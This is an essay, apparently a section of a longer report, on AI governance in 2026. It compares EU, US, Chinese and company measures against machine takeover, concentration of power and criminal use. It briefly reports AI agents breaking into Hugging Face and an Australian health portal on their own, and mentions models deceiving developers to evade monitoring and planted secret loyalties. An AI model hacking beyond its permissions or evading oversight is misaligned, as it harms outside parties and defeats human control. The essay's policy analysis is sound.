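Under Plan A, each country regulates its own companies and the others verify what happens in its data centres, with no single global regulator. The policy commentator Séb Krier objected that governments might expand their power in the name of transparency. According to Hamamoto, the team replied that the American government already has great power over AI companies and that public research would let citizens see how it used that power.

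This protects well against secret abuse but less well against abuse that the two governments tolerate in each other. American and Chinese inspectors would look for forbidden training runs, but they would have little reason to object if the other government used permitted AI to watch its own citizens. Smaller countries would also have less say. In the scenario, the United States gets 35% of the compute and robots, China gets 20% and the rest of the world gets 45%, with most of that last share going to nuclear powers and countries with data centres or chip factories. In 2032 every American adult receives a dividend of $45,000, while people elsewhere receive an average of $1,200. The team calls this difference "a concession to political reality" and doesn't consider it fair.

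In the scenario, only 8% of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37, and most live on the dividend. They would therefore still depend on the state, which Kulveit and colleagues warn about, no matter how many companies offered AI.

In 2040 people begin to give up control deliberately. Alexander describes aligned AI systems that have the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons and would refuse to help with a coup, while elected leaders continue to make everyday policy. People hand over more and more institutions and equipment, until they can no longer shut the systems down. Teslo's objection to a permanent transfer of power applies here even if the AI is trustworthy. The process starts when regulators gradually loosen safety requirements, so anyone who wants voters to decide would have to write that into the agreement beforehand.

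## What governments and companies have done so far

No government has adopted any of the plans in *AI 2040*. By December 2026, the European Union and China were enforcing rules for AI developers, and California and New York had passed their own laws. The US federal government relied mainly on promises from the leading companies.

| Measure | Whom it binds | Strongest sanction | Machine takeover | Power concentration | Criminal use |
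|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Companies that offer AI in the EU | Removal from the EU market | In part | Some kinds of surveillance only | In part |
| California's frontier AI law | Developers of the largest models | Fine of $1 million per violation | In part | Hardly | In part |
| New York's law, from January 2027 | Large developers | Fine of $3 million for repeat violations | In part | Hardly | In part |
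| China's generative AI rules | Companies that offer AI to the Chinese public | Closure of a service | No | No, they strengthen the ruling party | In part |
| White House accord | Nobody in law, though six companies signed it | None | In part | No | In part |
| Companies' own safety policies | Each company, until it changes its policy | None from outside | In part | Hardly | In part |

"In part" usually means that a developer must look for the danger and report what it finds. None of these measures limits how fast companies may improve their AI. Setting such a limit is the main aim of Plan A and of MIRI's draft treaty.

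### Europe's AI Act

The European Commission's *AI Act* lists nine banned AI practices, including social scoring, untargeted scraping of faces to build recognition databases, and real-time biometric identification by police in public places. These bans come closer than anything else in the table to limiting what a government may do to its own citizens. But the police ban has exceptions, and the Act exempts military and national security uses, so it wouldn't cover the robot soldiers in Davidson's coup scenarios.

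The Act also regulates general-purpose models. If a developer trains one with more than 10²⁵ operations, the law presumes that it could cause large-scale harm, and the developer must assess the dangers, reduce them and report serious incidents. Many leading developers have signed a code of practice that commits them to considering weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control.

These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission can now evaluate models before release, restrict access to the market, and fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €30 billion could therefore face a fine of up to €900 million. If it expected a delay for safety to cost €2 billion, it might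 choose not to delay even if it were certain to be fined. Losing access to the whole European market would be a much stronger deterrent.

The Commission has started to use these powers. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of the riskiest models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, where these affected the EU, and what the companies had changed afterwards (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

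The EU still depends heavily on what companies choose to tell it. A member of the European Parliament who helped write the Act complained that the EU had learned of OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). In July the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). An open letter summarised by Uuk calls for the EU to build its own capacity to check developers' claims about compute and test results. Until it does, a company that understates a danger has a fair chance of not being caught.

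The Act's duties mostly apply when a company puts a model on the European market. A developer that kept its best system for its own research could largely avoid them, and this is the case Cotra worries about most.

### California, New York and China

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026 and covers models used internally. It applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, meaning events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. These include a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. Developers must send the state summaries of the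 risks they find in their internal models. Developers may not punish employees who report a serious danger.

The state can't block a model under this law, and the fines are small. A company with annual revenue of $30 billion takes in $1 million about every 18 minutes. The law does require a developer to follow its own published plan, but the developer can rewrite the plan at any time if it publishes the new version and gives a reason.

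The duty to report incidents is also limited. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring counts only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Agents that break into another company's servers but hurt nobody might meet neither test.

Older laws may cover such cases better. OpenAI faces a class action under California's computer-crime law over the Hugging Face attack, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. If the court finds the company liable for what its agents did on their own, every developer will have a financial reason to control its agents, whether or not Congress acts.

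New York's RAISE Act resembles California's law, but developers get 72 hours instead of 15 days to report a serious incident, and a new state office will oversee them. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus on rules of this kind, which require developers to write and publish their own safety frameworks. The published frameworks give outsiders something to check, but the company still makes the hardest decision, which is how much risk is acceptable.

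China regulates AI mainly as a source of information. Since August 2023, companies whose generative AI could influence public opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering it to the public. The output must reflect "core socialist values" and must not encourage people to overthrow the state. Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated content, which makes some kinds of fraud harder. The 2023 rules exempt models that a company or research institute doesn't offer to the public, so they do little about a takeover that begins inside a laboratory. They also add to the power of a government that no court or election restrains, so they firmly control companies but don't protect the public from the people who run the state.

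### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, leaders of Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX (which owns the developer xAI) signed a joint commitment at the White House. They promised internal controls to stop models from breaking into computer systems, a team to run those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to check that the company fixes any problems. *多家美科技企业签署人工智能安全自律协议* (央广网, 2026), a report by the Chinese state broadcaster, adds that companies are to pay particular attention to cyberattacks, biological risks and chemical threats.

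President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball notes that the White House announced no means of enforcing it. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, objects that the auditors' reports go to each company's own board and not to any public authority. This is a serious weakness in a case like that of Reeves, the fictional project leader who plants a secret loyalty. A board that supports its chief executive could read a worrying audit and do nothing, and legislators would never hear of it.

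In October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It has no statutory authority (Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). It first met officially on 15 October and has until 12 February 2027 to settle how the government should handle AI. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the task force commissioned a study of AI risks at that meeting but discussed no new laws or rules. A defence official is to build a system for developers to report hacks and other failures early.

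That system could be useful even without penalties. According to Görgen, OpenAI learned in August that one of its agents had broken into the portal of Australia's public health system, but didn't tell the Australian government until 10 September, through a public mailbox. A known contact and a standard form would remove some excuses for such delays. But the reports will go to the executive branch, and Davidson and colleagues want companies to inform legislators as well.

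In December, the task force and the six companies agreed on the accord's first deadlines. By 31 December, each company is to set up its safety team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to have held a meeting of the board committee. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Each company writes its own standards, which are due a month after the deadline for hiring an auditor.

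The list of signatories also has gaps. Microsoft isn't one of the six, although its chief executive attended the lunch. Moonshot and Amazon, which developed the best Chinese and American open-weight models in Raschka's December comparison, didn't sign either. A criminal who wants a model without safeguards would probably start with an open-weight one, so the accord is least useful against criminal misuse, which is the danger it describes in most detail.

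### Three bills in Congress

Congress has produced many proposals on frontier AI but has passed no law. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

Much of the argument has been about whether federal law should override state AI laws. A June draft, the Great American AI Act, would for three years override state laws on the development of AI models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Charlie Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal safety framework yet proposed, but thought this clause would make it do more harm than good. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the first version of another bill, the FRONTIER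 Act, also aimed to replace differing state rules with uniform national ones.

By December the leading proposals had dropped this idea. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three of them. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, and none would override stronger state laws. The revised FRONTIER Act relies on independent organisations to verify models and sets no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act also uses independent verifiers but would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues consider this, in effect, a formal version of what the Trump administration already does.

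The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone uses them, even internally. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions by their models against outsiders. The regulator could limit how fast a company's AI gains new capabilities and require a certain level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. This is the only measure in the bills or existing laws that deals directly with an intelligence explosion.

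Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it passed, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once. On Mozilla's estimate that the length of tasks closed models can complete doubles every 5.5 months, models would by then handle tasks

2^(18/5.5) ≈ 10

times as long as on the day it passed. Rules that describe today's models in detail could be out of date before they applied, so the emergency power may matter more than the standards.

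The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that a testing requirement is only as strong as the staff and tools of the agency carrying it out. It adds that, with about five leading developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than testing by a new industry of private assessors. This argument favors the SAFE AI Act's approach.

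But all three bills would also strengthen the executive branch. The president can fire the commerce secretary, and so could use the power to block models to reward loyal companies and punish others. Independent verifiers reduce this danger somewhat, because a president would have to explain why a model that had passed their tests was still unacceptable. A law could reduce it further by requiring the government to publish its reasons and letting companies appeal quickly to a court.

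It is uncertain whether federal legislation will pass. Trump opposes it, and the SAFE AI Act has just one Republican backer. The Democrats won both chambers in November, partly because of worries about AI and data centres, according to voter surveys that Uuk cites from the *Financial Times*. They will still need Republican votes to override a veto.

### What companies promised themselves

Before governments acted, the main safeguard was each developer's own safety policy. Anthropic published the best-known one in 2023, committing to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind the models' dangers. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. It argued that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world might be less safe.

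The company is applying Dafoe's argument about competition to itself. The argument may well be correct, but it implies that a promise to pause is least reliable when rivals are close behind, as they were throughout 2026.

On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The Next Web reported that the signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster. With such different views, they agree more on the charge of inconsistency than on a remedy. The Center's newsletter counted more than 1,000 signers within a week.

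Anthropic can point out that it has asked for rules that would bind everyone. According to Duball, no chief executive has called more loudly than Anthropic's Dario Amodei for the industry to pace itself. In September, Amodei gave the Senate majority leader suggestions for a bill on catastrophic risks. A company that believes only common rules can work can ask for them and keep competing until they exist without contradicting itself. But the public can't easily tell such a company from one that asks for rules because it doesn't expect to get them.

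OpenAI has reportedly closed its Preparedness team, which it set up in 2023 to measure whether its models were becoming capable of catastrophic harm. OpenAI may have moved this work elsewhere, so the closure doesn't prove that it tests less. The White House accord calls for this kind of internal team, but the closure shows how little protection one offers when the company can dissolve it.

Companies can also ignore the teams they have. Months before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI employees warned managers that nobody was adequately monitoring new models during tests. Managers told them testing had to move quickly to meet the release schedule, according to a *New York Times* report that Görgen summarises. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind now plan a joint body, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which would define how developers report incidents. Common standards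 would ease the competitive problem that led Anthropic to abandon its pledge. But the companies would be writing the rules for reporting their own failures, and a new competitor could decline to join.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026 a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon tested whether a developer can limit how a government uses its AI. Anthropic's terms barred the Pentagon from using its AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded the right to use it for any lawful purpose. The Pentagon argued that elected governments, not suppliers, should decide how the armed forces operate. Anthropic answered that the law had not caught up with AI. Officials may legally buy personal data, it said, and AI could combine that data into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life.

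Anthropic refused to give way. On 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label intended for suppliers that a foreign adversary might exploit. Within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, which it said contained similar limits.

Anthropic sued. In March Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, suspended the president's order and Hegseth's designation, finding that the government had probably punished the company for criticising it in public. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a second designation made under a different law. These interim rulings left Anthropic able to work for other agencies but not for the Pentagon. Relations later improved enough for Amodei to dine alone with Trump two days before signing the accord.

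The company's refusal kept its own AI out of two kinds of work, but the Pentagon could still buy AI elsewhere. Davidson and colleagues recommend buying from several suppliers to protect against secret loyalties, but this also makes it easier to replace a supplier that refuses an improper order. A refusal is much more effective if every supplier has the same limits, which only a law can guarantee.

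Lin's ruling restrained the president more effectively than the contract did. It came within a month, which is fast for a court, and the government still relied on human officials who would obey it. The dispute was also about permission to use AI in the future. A judge would have had far less influence over a surveillance system already running in secret, or over robot soldiers that already had their orders.

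Congress has not settled whether the American military may let machines decide whom to kill. The Pentagon has its own policy on human judgment in the use of autonomous weapons, but a defense secretary can change it. The decision therefore depends largely on negotiations between government officials and company executives.

### The votes against data centres

Voters have had more success restricting data centres than AI models. On 3 November 2026, they voted on 41 local data-centre measures in ten states, by CNBC's count, and Political Wire reported that they sided against the industry in nearly every one. Capital B reported that the exception was Harwood, a small town in North Dakota. Opponents worried mostly about electricity bills, water and air pollution.

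These votes bind developers in a way that the White House accord doesn't, because a company can't build where local law forbids it. They are also an example of the leverage that Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose. AI companies still need land, power and permits, and communities can refuse to provide them.

Their effect on the larger dangers is doubtful, however. A company that one town rejects can usually build in another, and a general shortage of sites would delay every developer without making any model safer. If enough American towns refused, some companies might build in countries where residents cannot vote on such projects, which would help autocrats. The results matter more as a signal to legislators. They have not yet changed how anyone develops AI, so they fall well short of Jedlička's social singularity.

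### What no rule covers

The EU, California and China can penalise companies that break their AI rules, and New York will soon be able to. Almost all restraints on the US government's use of advanced AI come from older law: the constitution, the courts and ordinary limits on surveillance. None of the new rules requires military or police AI to refuse illegal orders, or requires anyone to check models for secret loyalties before a government uses them, although an auditor could choose to check. Legislators have therefore done the least about the danger of a coup through a head of government, which nonplus considers the most likely kind of coup.

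This gap exists partly because governments write the rules. They have an interest in protecting themselves from rogue models, terrorists and powerful companies. Limiting their own control over loyal AI would mean giving up power, and opponents or courts may have to force them to do it.

Machine takeover has received more attention than elite control, but mostly through disclosure rules. If a developer finds that its newest system is misaligned, California may learn of it and the EU may keep the system off the European market. Neither has a clear power to make an American company stop using the system internally. The SAFE AI Act would create such a power.

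Hardly any law addresses gradual disempowerment. The closest is the EU's requirement that people oversee AI in areas such as hiring, credit and public services. Companies were due to comply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed these rules to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that other laws already regulate.
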